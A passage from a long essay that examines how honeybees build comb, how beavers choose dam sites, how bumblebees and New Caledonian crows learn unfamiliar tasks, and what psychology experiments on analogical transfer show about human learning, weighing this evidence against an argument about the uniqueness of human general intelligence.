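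Shima, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Honeybee adaptability to square comb foundation*, describe the dispute as unresolved, though they lean towards the view that bees shape the hexagons themselves. They cite X-ray images of growing comb which suggest that bees make hexagonal cells directly. These images are hard to reconcile with reports that cells start out round, unless the round stage is very brief. Wasps provide a better reason to doubt the physical explanation. Hornets and paper wasps also build neat hexagons, but from chewed plant fibre, which does not melt, so insects can make hexagons without runny wax. Honeybees could conceivably reach the same shape by a different route, since they and social wasps have been separate lineages for 179 million years, according to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Solving the imperfect comb*.

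Even if warm wax did flow, its flow could not explain the whole pattern. Nazzi (2016), in *The hexagonal shape of the honeycomb cells depends on the construction behavior*, points out that hexagons appear only if cells of equal width already have six neighbours each. That arrangement depends on where the bees put the cells.

The most detailed test so far, *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space* (Gallo, Bridges and colleagues, 2026), came out on 6 October 2026. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues suspected that bees have no rule about hexagons. In their account, each worker tries to make a round cell of a certain size, and the wall between neighbouring cells settles where the workers' efforts balance. Three cells that meet at a point would then share the 360° equally and get 120° each, which makes a hexagon. Two cells built against a straight barrier have only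 180° to share, so each should get 90°.

The researchers tested this on three colonies in southern England. They welded strips of wax onto small wax sheets and measured the corners of the cells that bees built against them. The larger of the two angles on either side of a shared wall averaged 95° against the wax strip and 94° against the hive's wooden frame. Because the researchers always took the larger angle, the average would be a little above 90° even if the bees aimed for exactly 90°. As building went on, the bees wore the wax strip away and added cells on its other side. They also moved walls they had already built, and where three cells now met, the larger angle averaged 124°.

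In a second experiment, the team pressed dents into both sides of a wax sheet, directly opposite each other, which never happens in natural comb. The bees built cells back to back with flat bases, at an average of 90.3° to the walls, compared with 116.2° in ordinary cells from the same hives. So the pyramid shape of ordinary bases comes from the offset between the two sides of the comb, not from an inherited design.

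The third experiment followed 350 cells near the line where two separate pieces of comb had just touched. After another 8 to 12 hours of work, the average unevenness of the cells' angles (measured as variance) had roughly halved. Small cells had tended to grow and large ones to shrink. The fall in average unevenness is more convincing than this change in size, because repeating any noisy measurement on the same cells makes the extremes appear to move towards the middle.

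These angles alone don't settle the older dispute. A soap film meets a flat wall at 90° and joins two other films at 120°, so runny wax would produce the same angles. The thermal images and the paper wasps count against the flowing-wax explanation. If the bees do the shaping, the new results suggest that a rule about sharing space with the neighbours is enough, so honeycomb is probably a case of a simple rule producing many bits of optimization.

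### Bees that had never seen comb

Most honeybees grow up inside a comb cell and spend their first days walking over comb, so they have many chances to learn from it. To test whether they do, experimenters removed larvae from the comb and raised them in round plastic cells. According to Gallo and Chittka's 2018 review, these bees built hexagonal cells without having seen one, but the cells varied greatly in size, had irregular bases, and in some cases were arranged in rotated or flower-like patterns. Young bees with access to normal comb, experienced workers, or both built normal comb.

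This is the most direct evidence on whether comb building is inborn, and it mostly supports Yudkowsky. A bee can make a recognisable comb without a model, but it seems to need experience to make a regular one. Gallo and Chittka compare this with birdsong, where inheritance supplies a rough template and the young bird learns the details.

The comparison with birdsong may be too strong. Bees from plastic cells differ from other bees in more than what they have seen, and a slightly abnormal body might also make a bee build uneven cells. Some of the successful bees had both comb and older workers around them, so it is hard to tell what they learned from. A colony that moves to a new home tends to hang its combs at the same angle to the Earth's magnetic field as before, which looks like memory. But according to the review, genetic differences between colonies could also affect how comb is laid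 out.

The 2026 experiments make it less surprising that the isolated bees built hexagons. If hexagons come from packing circular cells together, a bee that had never seen a hexagon would still build them. It would inherit a preferred cell size and a habit of adjusting shared walls.

### Mismatched comb

Bees in a natural nest can't make every cell the same. They start a comb in several places at once and have to join the pieces, which rarely line up, and they need larger cells for drones, the male bees. In *Imperfect comb construction reveals the architectural abilities of honeybees*, Smith, Napp and Petersen (2021) studied how bees handle these problems. According to the American Bee Journal, the team gave twelve colonies wooden frames with nothing in them to guide the bees, and over 19 days the bees built comb on 23 of the frames. The team then photographed the comb and measured the cells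 with software.

Away from the joins, the cells were very regular. Worker cells were 5.4 mm wide with an area of 25.7 square millimetres, give or take 0.9, and drone cells were 6.6 mm wide with an area of 37.5. Near the joins, the bees built cells with four to nine sides. Five-sided and seven-sided cells were the most common irregular shapes, and they often came in pairs or triplets, so that one cell's extra wall made up for its neighbour's missing one. Where the bees switched from worker to drone cells, they built cells of intermediate size.

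Smith and colleagues also compared the joins with two mathematical models, one that used only local information and one that searched for the best solution across many cells at once. The bees did about as well as the second model. The researchers concluded that workers anticipate the problem and act as architects.

Gallo and Chittka were less sure in their accompanying commentary, *Stigmergy versus behavioral flexibility and planning in honeybee comb construction*. They pointed out that the irregular zone extends only 15 to 20 mm, less than the span of a bee's legs, so a worker can feel both pieces of comb at once and needs no mental picture of the whole. The intermediate cells might not require foresight either, since a bee attending only to the wall in front of it would produce the same transition as one that had planned it. If a bee adds three walls of drone length (3.8 mm) to three existing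 worker walls (3.2 mm), the cell's perimeter is 21 mm, halfway between the 19.2 mm of a worker cell and the 22.8 mm of a drone cell.

The commentary argues that, in general, the unit of behaviour affects which explanation looks simpler. If bees needed a separate inborn routine for each shape of cell, they would need absurdly many, and planning would look like the simpler explanation. But if the unit is a single wall, one adjustable routine covers all the shapes.

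### Foundations with the wrong cells

Beekeepers usually give their bees a foundation, a thin sheet with hexagons marked on it. Gharooni-Fard and colleagues 3D-printed foundations with cells of the wrong size. They put 50 frames with these foundations into ten colonies in Colorado, at least three for each size, and X-rayed the finished comb. The areas in the table are multiples of the area of a normal worker cell.

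| Printed cells | What the bees did | Average finished cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Filled most of the cells with wax and started again on top | not given |
| 0.75 | Covered some cells and spread the others into the space | 1.09 |
| 1 | Followed the pattern, with cells tilted by about 9° | 1 |
| 1.5 | Followed the pattern, tilted by about 23° | 1.49 |
| 2 | Followed the pattern, tilted by about 27° | 1.89 |
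| 3 | Built a second layer of cells on the printed edges | 0.94 |
| 4 | Built in all directions, with no consistent pattern | not given |

Four cells with 0.75 times the normal area take up the same space as three normal ones, so a builder who wanted normal cells should cover one in four. The bees covered 24%. Tilting reduced the area of the double-sized cells, measured straight across, to 1.54 times normal, close to the 1.61 of a natural drone cell. Larger cells did not always tilt more, since those on the 1.75 foundation tilted less than those on the 1.5.

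The last two rows of the table are the most informative about how, or whether, the bees think. On the triple-sized foundation, they placed a new cell over every corner where three printed cells met and another in the middle of each printed cell. Each printed cell shares each of its six corners with two others, so there are two corner cells and one central cell for every printed one, and three normal cells fit exactly. Bees already centre cells on three-way corners in natural comb, when they build one side against the back of the other, so they did not need a new technique for this foundation.

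In theory, the quadruple-sized cells have a neat solution too, with one new cell in the middle of each printed cell and one over the midpoint of each of its walls. The bees didn't find it, perhaps because nothing in natural comb resembles it. It may also be because such cells would have little to rest on, in which case a human would have had trouble as well. Gharooni-Fard and colleagues say that the range of solutions might suggest planning, but that their experiment wasn't designed to test for it.

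Shima and colleagues tried squares instead. Their bees, a single colony on a rooftop in Sapporo, demolished squares with sides of 2.4 or 4 mm and built ordinary hexagons in their place. They kept the 6 mm squares and built upwards from them, curving the walls inwards to make rounded cells. When the squares were in a grid, the cells were too, with unusable gaps between them. Bees normally leave about 5.2 mm between opposite walls, and Shima and colleagues suspect that this distance is what matters to them. That would explain why the bees removed the 4 mm squares, which were too narrow, but kept the 6 mm ones, which were close enough, even though the resulting cells weren't hexagonal and wasted some space. Bees aiming for the efficient design would presumably have torn out the 6 mm squares as well.

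### Huber's glass walls

The best evidence that bees plan still comes from Huber's experiments. Bees avoid attaching comb to glass, so he used glass to block their usual building sites. Under a glass roof, the bees built upwards from the floor. When he made both the roof and the floor of glass, they built sideways from a wall. He then waited until a comb was partway across the box and covered the wall ahead of it with glass. Before reaching the wall, the bees turned the comb through a right angle and built towards wood. To make the bend, they built cells that were two to three times as wide on the outside as on the inside. Huber moved the glass several times, and each time the bees changed the direction of the comb.

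Gallo and Chittka estimate that the comb still had at least 5 cm to go, or half a day's work. They infer that the bees must have worked out where the comb would end up, judged the site unsuitable, chosen another, and somehow agreed on the new direction. They argue that natural selection can't have prepared bees for this, since bees never encountered glass in the wild.

Bees had to deal with bad surfaces long before they met glass. Hollow trees have wet, smooth and crumbling patches, and bees that checked the walls around a growing comb would have wasted less wax. The review suggests that scouts might have felt the wall and somehow passed the information on, and it recommends repeating the experiment while recording what each bee does. Modern researchers have found simpler priorities at the scale of a whole nest. When a team including scientists at Auburn University repeatedly disrupted the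 combs of some colonies, the bees repaired the connections between combs and kept the nest in one piece. The 2026 paper by Gallo, Chittka and colleagues explains individual cells without invoking complex cognition, but leaves open whether the course of a whole comb requires it.

If Huber was right, bees can plan. This would be an important fact about insects, but it would not show that their intelligence is general, because the bees in his glass box were still building comb.

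### Comb built in orbit

In April 1984, the Space Shuttle Challenger took honeybees into orbit for a week. A student named Poskevich proposed the experiment and reported the results with four others, led by Vandenberg, in *Apidologie* (1985). Most accounts mention about 3,400 workers and a queen, though NASA's *Astro-bees* (2024) lists 6,800 bees in two colonies.

The bees had more trouble flying than building comb. According to a timeline in Bee Culture, bees that tried to fly three days after the launch collided with the walls, but by the end of the week they flew normally. They built about 200 cm of comb, by NASA's figure (presumably square centimetres). During the flight, The Christian Science Monitor's *Between satellites and honeycombs, shuttle is a veritable beehive of activity* reported that the bees seemed to find the top of the box as good a place to build as the wax sheet the experimenters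 had provided.

The cells had normal dimensions, and several of the combs were flat and roughly parallel. On Earth, bees build cells that rise slightly towards the opening, but in orbit the cells had no consistent tilt. So bees evidently use gravity to set the slope but don't need it for the rest. This fits the later finding that they adjust each wall to its neighbours, which they can do without knowing which way is down. The experiment was a single short flight with bees that had grown up on Earth, so it can't show what bees raised in weightlessness would build.

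Honeybees on the flight built sound comb within days, though none of their ancestors had lived in weightlessness. This complicates the example of the Moon, because it means that success in an environment a species' ancestors never lived in is not enough to show a general mind. It also matters how much of the task the new environment changes. Engineers had supplied the bees with air, sugar syrup and a box, and comb building depended very little on gravity.

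### Beavers and running water

Young beavers usually stay with their parents for about two years, so a wild beaver that builds a good dam might have learned how from them. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson ruled this out in the 1960s with European beavers that he raised by hand and that had never seen a dam. When they first had access to running water, they built dams much like those of wild beavers.

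Wilsson also looked for what triggers building and found that sound matters a great deal. When he played recordings of running water through a loudspeaker, beavers piled material against it even though there was no water to hold back. The sound alone can therefore start the behaviour, and the animal doesn't first check whether a dam would do any good. This result is often quoted to show that beavers are automatons, but a cue can start a behaviour without controlling all of it.

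The French zoologist P. B. Richard reported that the beavers he observed did not respond mechanically to every sound of water, and that they could find and block a pipe that was quietly draining their pond. If so, beavers also pay attention to the water level or to the current at the inlet. These observations are old and cover only a few animals, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements of comb. Wilsson's hand-reared beavers are good evidence that dam building is inborn. Richard's observations suggest some flexibility in repair, but they don't show how much of it comes from experience.

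Newer studies are mostly about where beavers build. Beavers dam only some of the waters they live in. The review *Beaver* explains that they feel safe in deep, slow water, so they usually build in small streams less than about 0.7 m deep and don't need to build in deeper water. *Catchment structure and functioning mediates beaver activity in contrasting lowland agricultural landscapes*, a field study from October 2026, compared two farmed catchments and found a similar preference. In one of them, beavers concentrated on the winding, wooded lower stretch and were much scarcer along the straightened channel through the fields upstream.

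A simple rule might produce much of this apparent good judgement. Shallow water running over stones is noisy and deep water is quiet, so a beaver that builds where it hears running water will tend to build where a dam is useful. Large rivers sweep dams away, so a survey would find few there whether or not beavers try to build them. A survey of finished dams therefore can't separate these explanations. Separating them would take an experiment that made deep water noisy or shallow water quiet.

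A restoration project at Bridge Creek came closer to an experiment on the beavers themselves. From 2009, people built imitation dams there to help a threatened population of steelhead trout. By 2013 the creek had 236 dams, of which beavers had made 115, according to *Ecosystem experiment reveals benefits of natural and simulated beaver dams*. The beavers' total rises to 171 if it includes the imitation dams they had built on, so they must have taken over 56 of those. Like bees given a printed foundation, they built in their own way on what someone else had started. The number of dams probably rose because more beavers could live there, and the increase is not evidence that they had learned anything new.

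### What "born with" leaves out

The evidence suggests that bees, at least, inherit a few habits rather than the finished design implied by Arbital's statement that the bee is "born with" its ability. These habits produce different results depending on the wax, the neighbours and the site, and experience then improves the work. Bees are therefore more adaptable than the short version of the argument implies, but flexibility within a domain doesn't count against the argument.

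The argument's weaker assumption is that an inborn skill must be narrow. Gallo and Chittka note that people have an inborn predisposition for language, and that language makes many other abilities possible. The rearing experiments show whether a skill is inborn, but not how widely it can be applied.

Besides building cells, bees use wax to make barriers at the entrance of the hive and to encase dead mice that are too large to drag out. When a comb broke loose one winter, Huber saw bees prop it up with pillars and cross-beams and then strengthen the other combs too. If domains are defined narrowly, these could count as several crafts, but they all serve the hive and may all be as old as the species. None of these experimenters asked a bee or a beaver to make something that its ancestors had no use for. The closest anyone has come is to train bees in the laboratory, with sugar as the reward,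 on artificial tasks that have nothing to do with wax.

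## Experiments that teach animals unfamiliar tasks

A beaver's failure to build a hive is no evidence about its mind, because beavers have no wax glands. People don't make wax either, but they can take it from bees or use another material, and shape it with hands that can hold almost any tool. Part of the human advantage in this example therefore comes from hands, and we can't tell from the example how large that part is.

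A fairer test gives an animal an unfamiliar task that its body can perform. Bumblebees suit such tests because they can push and pull small objects and will work for sugar. Most of the bumblebee experiments come from Lars Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary University of London or from people who have worked with him, so they are not fully independent.

### Trained step by step

Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, put artificial flowers under a transparent table that was too low for bees to squeeze beneath. Each flower was a blue disc with a cup of sugar water in the middle and a string that stuck out past the table's edge. The bees already knew that blue discs held sugar. In their first five minutes, none of 291 bees got a flower out; they tried to reach the sugar through the tabletop.

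The researchers then trained 40 bees in four steps. The flowers were half covered at first, then three-quarters covered, then completely hidden just inside the edge. In the last step the flower was 2 cm in, and a bee had to pull the string to get it. Twenty-three bees completed all four steps, after about five hours of training on average. Larger and smaller bees did equally well, so the successful ones didn't simply have a longer reach.

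This kind of training requires very little understanding, because at each step the bee only has to do slightly more than what just earned it sugar. Another test suggests that newly trained bees didn't understand what the string was for. When the researchers removed the blue disc and tied the string to the clear cup alone, only 2 of 15 bees got the sugar. After each bee had pulled strings 20 times over two days, 11 of the 15 succeeded, probably because they had learned to associate the string itself with food.

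Of 25 untrained bees that had a second try, two got the sugar. Both moved the string by accident while trying to reach the flower, and they took about four minutes, compared with 22 seconds for experienced bees. No other untrained bee succeeded in any of the experiments, although some had more than ten tries.

### Learned from other bees

The person in Yudkowsky's example learns by watching. Alem and colleagues tested whether bees can too by putting 25 of them, one at a time, in a small clear-sided box to watch a trained bee pull strings. After ten demonstrations, 15 of the 25 pulled a string at their first attempt. Another 15 bees were shown flowers that an experimenter moved with hidden threads. None of them learned to pull the string, though they may not have been paying attention to a flower that seemed to move by itself.

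The observers had learned less than their success suggests. The researchers gave another 27 bees long strings coiled under the table instead of straight ones, so that the first few tugs didn't move the flower, and all 27 failed. Alem and colleagues concluded that watching had taught the bees where to go and drawn their attention to the string, and that the bees then learned to pull by trial and error, because each tug on a straight string brought the flower closer. Three of eight very experienced bees did manage the coiled string, which suggests that with enough practice a bee no longer needs to see the flower move.

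Even this limited kind of learning can sustain a tradition. The researchers put one trained bee in each of three colonies and let the foragers visit the strings in pairs. After 150 visits per colony, 54 of 104 foragers had learned to pull the strings, while none had in three colonies without a trained bee. In one colony the trained bee died after 58 visits, but the skill kept spreading.

Bees can also depart from what they have seen. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Loukola, Perry and colleagues rewarded bees for moving a ball to the centre of a platform. According to Nature Today's *Bumble bee*, some bees watched a trained bee move the furthest ball, some saw a hidden magnet move it, and some found the ball already in the centre with the sugar. Those that watched a real or model bee learned best. Science News' *Score! Bumblebees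 see how to sink ball in goal* reports that only a few bees solved the task unaided.

Most of the successful observers then chose the ball nearest the centre, even if it was a different colour from the one they had seen move. Live Science's *Goal! Ball-Rolling Bees Score Big Science Wins* notes that some pulled the ball while walking backwards, although the demonstrator had walked forwards. So they weren't copying movements. They seem to have learned that a ball in the centre brings sugar, and to have found their own way of moving it there. Loukola and colleagues call this "unprecedented cognitive flexibility". But a bee that went to the centre and tried the first ball it met would usually pick the nearest one too, without comparing the effort involved.

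Puzzle-box experiments provide stronger evidence that bees can learn from each other what they can't discover alone. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) used a box that a bee could open with one push, and some bees opened it without help. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) added a second step. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one, which turned the lid and exposed the sugar. No bee opened a two-step box, although two colonies had access to the boxes for 12 days and a third for 24.

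The researchers couldn't train bees to push the blue tab either, until they put some sugar under it as a temporary reward. They then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for 30 to 40 sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although none of them had found sugar under the blue tab. Bridges and colleagues present this as the first evidence that a nonhuman animal can learn socially what it couldn't discover alone. They acknowledge that perhaps one bee in a million might solve the box by itself.

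The five bees may have learned something simpler than a two-step task. Some trained bees pushed the tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in a single movement. All five learners came from the ten pairs in which the trained bee squeezed. If the technique made no difference, this would happen by chance about 8% of the time (252 ways out of 3,003), so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. Bridges and colleagues think that squeezing merged the two steps and brought the first closer to the reward. They also point out that an observer following close behind would have squeezed through the same gap, making the right movement without having to imitate it.

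### Solved without a demonstration

In June 2026, a Finnish team reported that bumblebees could solve a new problem without a demonstration (Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues, 2026, *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*). The team adapted an experiment by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, in which chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a banana. The bees first learned that a blue "flower" on the floor meant sugar, and got used to a small foam ball. Next, the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees pushed the ball off to feed. For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. The chamber was too low for the bees to fly in, but its ceiling was too high for them to reach from the floor.

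About 75% of the bees rolled the ball into the right pit and climbed onto it (Prisco, 2026, *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*). Bees that knew the flower but not the ball failed, as did bees that knew neither. Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving* reports that Olli Loukola, the senior author, had expected a success rate of 15 to 20%.

Bumblebees like rolling balls even when there is nothing to gain, so some of them might have solved the problem by accident. In NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026), Loukola accepts this about the first test. The team therefore hid the flower behind a barrier, so that a bee couldn't see it from where the ball started and steer towards it. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports that 16 of 22 bees succeeded. In the hardest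 version there were two hidden compartments, and the bees had previously seen the flower in one of them. Nichola Raihani writes in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?* that the bees overwhelmingly took the ball to the correct side. If they had been rolling it at random, they would have taken it to both sides, so aimless play is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear why the bees took the ball there. In the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". But the description published with the data lists moving the ball to get sugar as part of the pre-training. Raihani finds the barrier experiments "difficult to dismiss" but suspects that the bees succeeded only because they had learned that moving the ball brings food.

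Loukola gave Prisco a different explanation for the training, which is that bees fear new objects and first have to learn that the ball is safe. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the bees that knew only the flower had neither got used to the ball nor earned sugar by moving it. A useful comparison would have been bees that had lived with the ball but never gained anything from moving it.

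Raihani's explanation doesn't fully explain the result, since the bees had learned to push the ball away from the flower and the test required the opposite. They may also have been recreating a familiar scene. In training, the ball and the flower were together just before the bees got their sugar, so a bee might bring the ball back to the flower and only then discover that it could climb up. Smithsonian magazine reports that the team hopes to find out whether bees can tell a useful object from a useless one. If bees trained with both a ball and a disc too flat to help, and then took only the ball, the familiar scene would not explain their choice.

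New Caledonian crows had less preparation for a different task. In *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018) first gave eight wild-caught birds long sticks, and all eight used them to push food out of a box. The researchers then replaced the sticks with syringe parts and short rods, which were too short on their own but could be fitted together. Without being shown how, four crows joined two pieces after roughly four to six minutes of handling them, and used the longer tool to get the food. Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan also joined two bamboo sticks, but only after a person had poked a finger into the end of one.

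The crows might have found the solution by accident. They have an inherited tendency to poke sticks into holes, so a bird looking for food in a syringe could have jammed a rod into it and then noticed that it had a longer tool. Von Bayern and colleagues consider this unlikely because the birds' attention was on the box and they pushed the pieces together slowly and firmly, whereas crows searching for food make rapid jabs.

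In a later test, the crows chose a joined tool first in 79% of trials when the food was far away and in 29% when a short piece would reach it. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the four birds, but the crows evidently weren't joining pieces just because they enjoyed it. The researchers reject gradual reinforcement as an explanation but admit that the mental processes "remain opaque for now".

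The last part of the crow experiment also shows how to separate physical limits from mental ones. The pieces were so short that the birds needed at least three. A crow called Mango tried to add a third piece in the first trial but couldn't push it in hard enough. He succeeded from the fourth trial on, and made some tools from four pieces. Two other crows never tried to add a third piece. Counting only successes would not have distinguished the three birds in the first trial, but Mango's attempt showed that his difficulty was with his grip. Similarly, Bhambore says in Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* that a few of the bumblebees counted as failures because they ignored the ball and tried to drink while hanging from the ceiling.

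### Bees, crows and the person in the example

The table compares these results with what Yudkowsky and Bostrom say, or imply, about a person who learns from bees and beavers.

| | Bumblebees | New Caledonian crows | The person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needed | Four steps for strings, less after watching another bee | Practice with a long stick | None beyond watching |
| Combining learned skills unprompted | Possibly, with the ball and the flower | Joined pieces without having learned to | Puts honeycomb into a dam |
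| Distance from foraging | Unnatural objects, but always for sugar | Close to natural tool use | Neither craft need produce food |
| Learning without reward | Weak | Not tested | Taken for granted |

The difference in training between bees and people is smaller than it looks. The person in the 2008 version only watches, but the engineer of 2013 has had years of schooling, which also breaks hard tasks into steps and rewards pupils for completing them. Five hours of training for a bee is little by comparison. But the bees needed help with much more basic steps. A person who had seen a flower tied to a string would hardly need to practise with flowers at four different distances.

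Combining skills is closest to what the honeycomb dam requires. Bees in the ceiling test used what they had learned about the flower and the ball to do something neither lesson had taught them. Great tits have also combined separately learned steps to open a puzzle box, according to Bridges and colleagues. So combining learned skills isn't exclusively human. But the experimenters had taught the bees only a few things, all relevant to the test, and had put the ball within reach. A person who thinks of honeycomb while building a dam has to pick it out from everything else they know, with no sign that it will be useful.

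None of these tasks takes the animal far from foraging. Arab News' *Bees can learn to roll a ball for food* (2017) describes the ball experiment as the first evidence of bees learning a skill not directly related to foraging, but the bees were still working for sugar. The movements weren't entirely new either. Bumblebees pull debris and corpses out of their nests, and the biologist Dave Goulson told Science News that they drag nest material around while walking backwards. The crows' task was even closer to foraging. *A novel tool-use mode in animals* (Jacobs, von Bayern and Osvath, 2016) points out that they may get much of their daily food by using tools. They already used sticks to reach food, though joining two together was new to them.

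Bees and people differ most clearly in what they do without a reward. Bees that had no demonstrator soon lost interest in the closed two-step boxes. Even bees in training tended to give up when the researchers removed the sugar under the blue tab, and the researchers had to lure some back with boxes that were already open. The five observers did learn an unrewarded step, but it led to sugar moments later. Ball rolling is an exception, because bumblebees do it for no obvious gain. None of these experiments tested whether bees learn something from this play and later use it to solve a problem, as a curious person does. People usually expect some reward too, such as wages or praise, but they can work towards it for years.

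### How much of "unique" survives

The strongest form of the claim that other animals can't learn outside their inherited domains is hard to maintain, because these bumblebees learned to pull strings and open puzzle boxes, which none of their ancestors had to do. A defender could answer that all these tasks belong to one inherited domain, getting food by moving objects. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky counted the many ways people feed themselves as evidence of human breadth. Anyone who treats fishing and farming as separate domains should, to be fair, also count the bees' tasks separately.

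A stronger defence is that the experiments don't show breadth in any one animal. The bees that pulled strings, which Alem and colleagues killed after testing, were not the ones that opened boxes or rolled balls. A list of everything bumblebees have learned therefore exaggerates what any single bee has done. A list of human skills also combines many people, but some individuals have mastered several very different trades.

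Some of this difference comes from the length of a bee's life. Bridges and colleagues cite a study in which bumblebees foraged for an average of about eight days, and they needed about two days to train a bee on the two-step box. At that rate, a bee would have time to learn about four such tasks. Lifespan is a trait of the body, like wax glands, so the number of skills an animal acquires is a poor measure of its mind unless we also consider how long it had to learn them.

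Human learning can still be called unique in how far it extends. None of these bees or crows took up another species' craft, or kept working at something that would bring no food for a long time. But humans and these animals differ in degree in their ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, learn them from others and combine what they have learned, so the 2011 chapter's "can't learn" should become "learns much less, and with more help". Even this weaker claim rests partly on a lack of tests. A better experiment would give one animal a series of unrelated tasks and see whether it learned the later ones faster, using crows because bumblebees hardly live long enough.

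## Experiments on human transfer, and the honeycomb dam as a worked case

In Yudkowsky's example, a human looks at a hive and a dam, sees how each works, and combines them, apparently without effort. Since 1901, psychologists have studied how people carry knowledge from one task to another, and they have mostly found that people do it much less often than they could.

### Practice that stays put

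Around 1900, many teachers believed that hard subjects such as Latin trained the mind as a whole. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this idea on a small scale in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In one experiment, people made one to two thousand guesses at the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres, learning the true area after each guess. Before and after this training, they estimated other areas without being corrected. They improved less on unfamiliar shapes than on the rectangles, and all but one of them improved more on shapes similar to the rectangles than on different ones. In another experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both an e and an s, to see if this made them quicker at spotting other kinds of words.

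The benefit of practice varied even between areas of nearly the same size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but only 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a single jump like this could be luck, but four of the six series Thorndike and Woodworth examined had too many large jumps for luck to explain. They concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements", such as a habit of correcting for guesses that tend to be too low. They called the mind "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations", which fits the bee in Yudkowsky's example better than the human.

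Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet asked the same question about modern kinds of training. Their 2016 meta-analysis pooled the results of 24 studies of chess lessons in schools. On average, the lessons raised children's scores in mathematics, reading and cognitive tests by about 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But few of the studies compared chess with another new and enjoyable activity, so the improvement may have come from the novelty or the extra attention. Their 2017 meta-analysis of music lessons found an average gain of 0.16 standard deviations, with smaller gains in the better-designed studies.

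In 2019, Sala, Gobet and several colleagues pooled the meta-analyses, including those on working-memory training, in which people practise holding and updating information in their heads. Training improved performance on similar tasks, but its effect on dissimilar tasks was close to zero once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Sala and Gobet reached the same conclusion in 2020 in a larger review of music training, which covered 54 studies and nearly 7,000 children.

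Other kinds of learning seem to transfer further. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018, from data on more than 600,000 people, that an extra year of school raises IQ scores by one to five points. Ronny Scherer and colleagues found in 2019 that learning to program improved results on dissimilar tasks by about 0.47 standard deviations, though the comparison groups in some of the studies they reviewed are also open to doubt. A year of school is far longer and more varied than a course of chess lessons, and many of its tasks resemble parts of an IQ test, so the gain in IQ scores may be the sum of many near transfers.

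These studies test whether practice strengthens the mind in general. The honeycomb dam example requires only that a particular idea from the hive could be useful on a river, not that beekeeping makes someone cleverer about rivers.

### The general and the tumour

The best-known test of whether people carry a particular idea over to a new situation uses a problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy it, but also the healthy tissue on the way in. Weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet.

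In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave students a story with the same structure. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country, but mines on every road will explode under a large force. He splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together.

| What the students had | Number of students | Found the solution |
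|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, and advice to use it | 47 | 76% |
| The story memorised along with two others, and a hint that one might help | 12 | 92% |
| The same three stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| The story memorised alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| The same 17 students after a hint | 17 | 76% |

The figures include partial solutions. Memory can't explain the famous contrast between 92% with a hint and 20% without one, because both groups recalled the story about equally well (32 and 34 of its 43 parts, on average). The students without a hint knew the story but didn't think of using it. Even the 20% may overstate how many used the story unprompted, because only three students in that group found the solution, and two of them said they hadn't considered using the stories.

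In Pedone's (2001) summary of this work, about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with the story alone, and roughly another 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found the same advantage for people who received a hint.

Students do better with two examples, at least if they compare them. Gick and Holyoak (1983) report in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* that people who described what two such stories had in common often worked out the general principle as they did so, and those who described the principle well were more likely to solve the tumour problem. Being told the principle outright helped people who had read two stories, but not those who had read only one.

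Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, had some students compare two relevant stories and others read the same stories without comparing them. Before any hint, 47% of the first group found the solution, against 16% of the second. After a hint, the second group caught up (74%, against 68%). Comparing the stories therefore helped students notice the analogy, but once given a hint, they could apply it without having made the comparison.

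This benefit was fragile. In the next experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak had students fill out an unrelated questionnaire for about half an hour between the stories and the problem. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories then found the solution without a hint, and after a week only 7% did, no more than one would expect from people who had never seen a story. A hint still raised these figures to 71% and 47%. With a good deal of teaching, students could notice the connection even after a week and in a new setting. The researchers gave them three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions about the stories, and reworded the problem to bring out the feature it shared with the stories.

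Borrowing an idea can also narrow the solutions people consider or lead them to a bad one. In one of the 1980 experiments, 28% of students given no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2% of those given the general's story did. In another, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 24 who had him send small groups one after another down a single road, ten went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with three of the other 21. This can't work, because each dose affects the tumour and the healthy tissue equally.

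### Matching relations

Structure mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, is the leading account of what happens when an analogy does work. In this theory, people line up two situations by the relations within them and match the objects by their roles in those relations. The fortress corresponds to the tumour because each is the thing to overcome, and the army corresponds to the rays because each does the overcoming, even though an army looks nothing like a ray.

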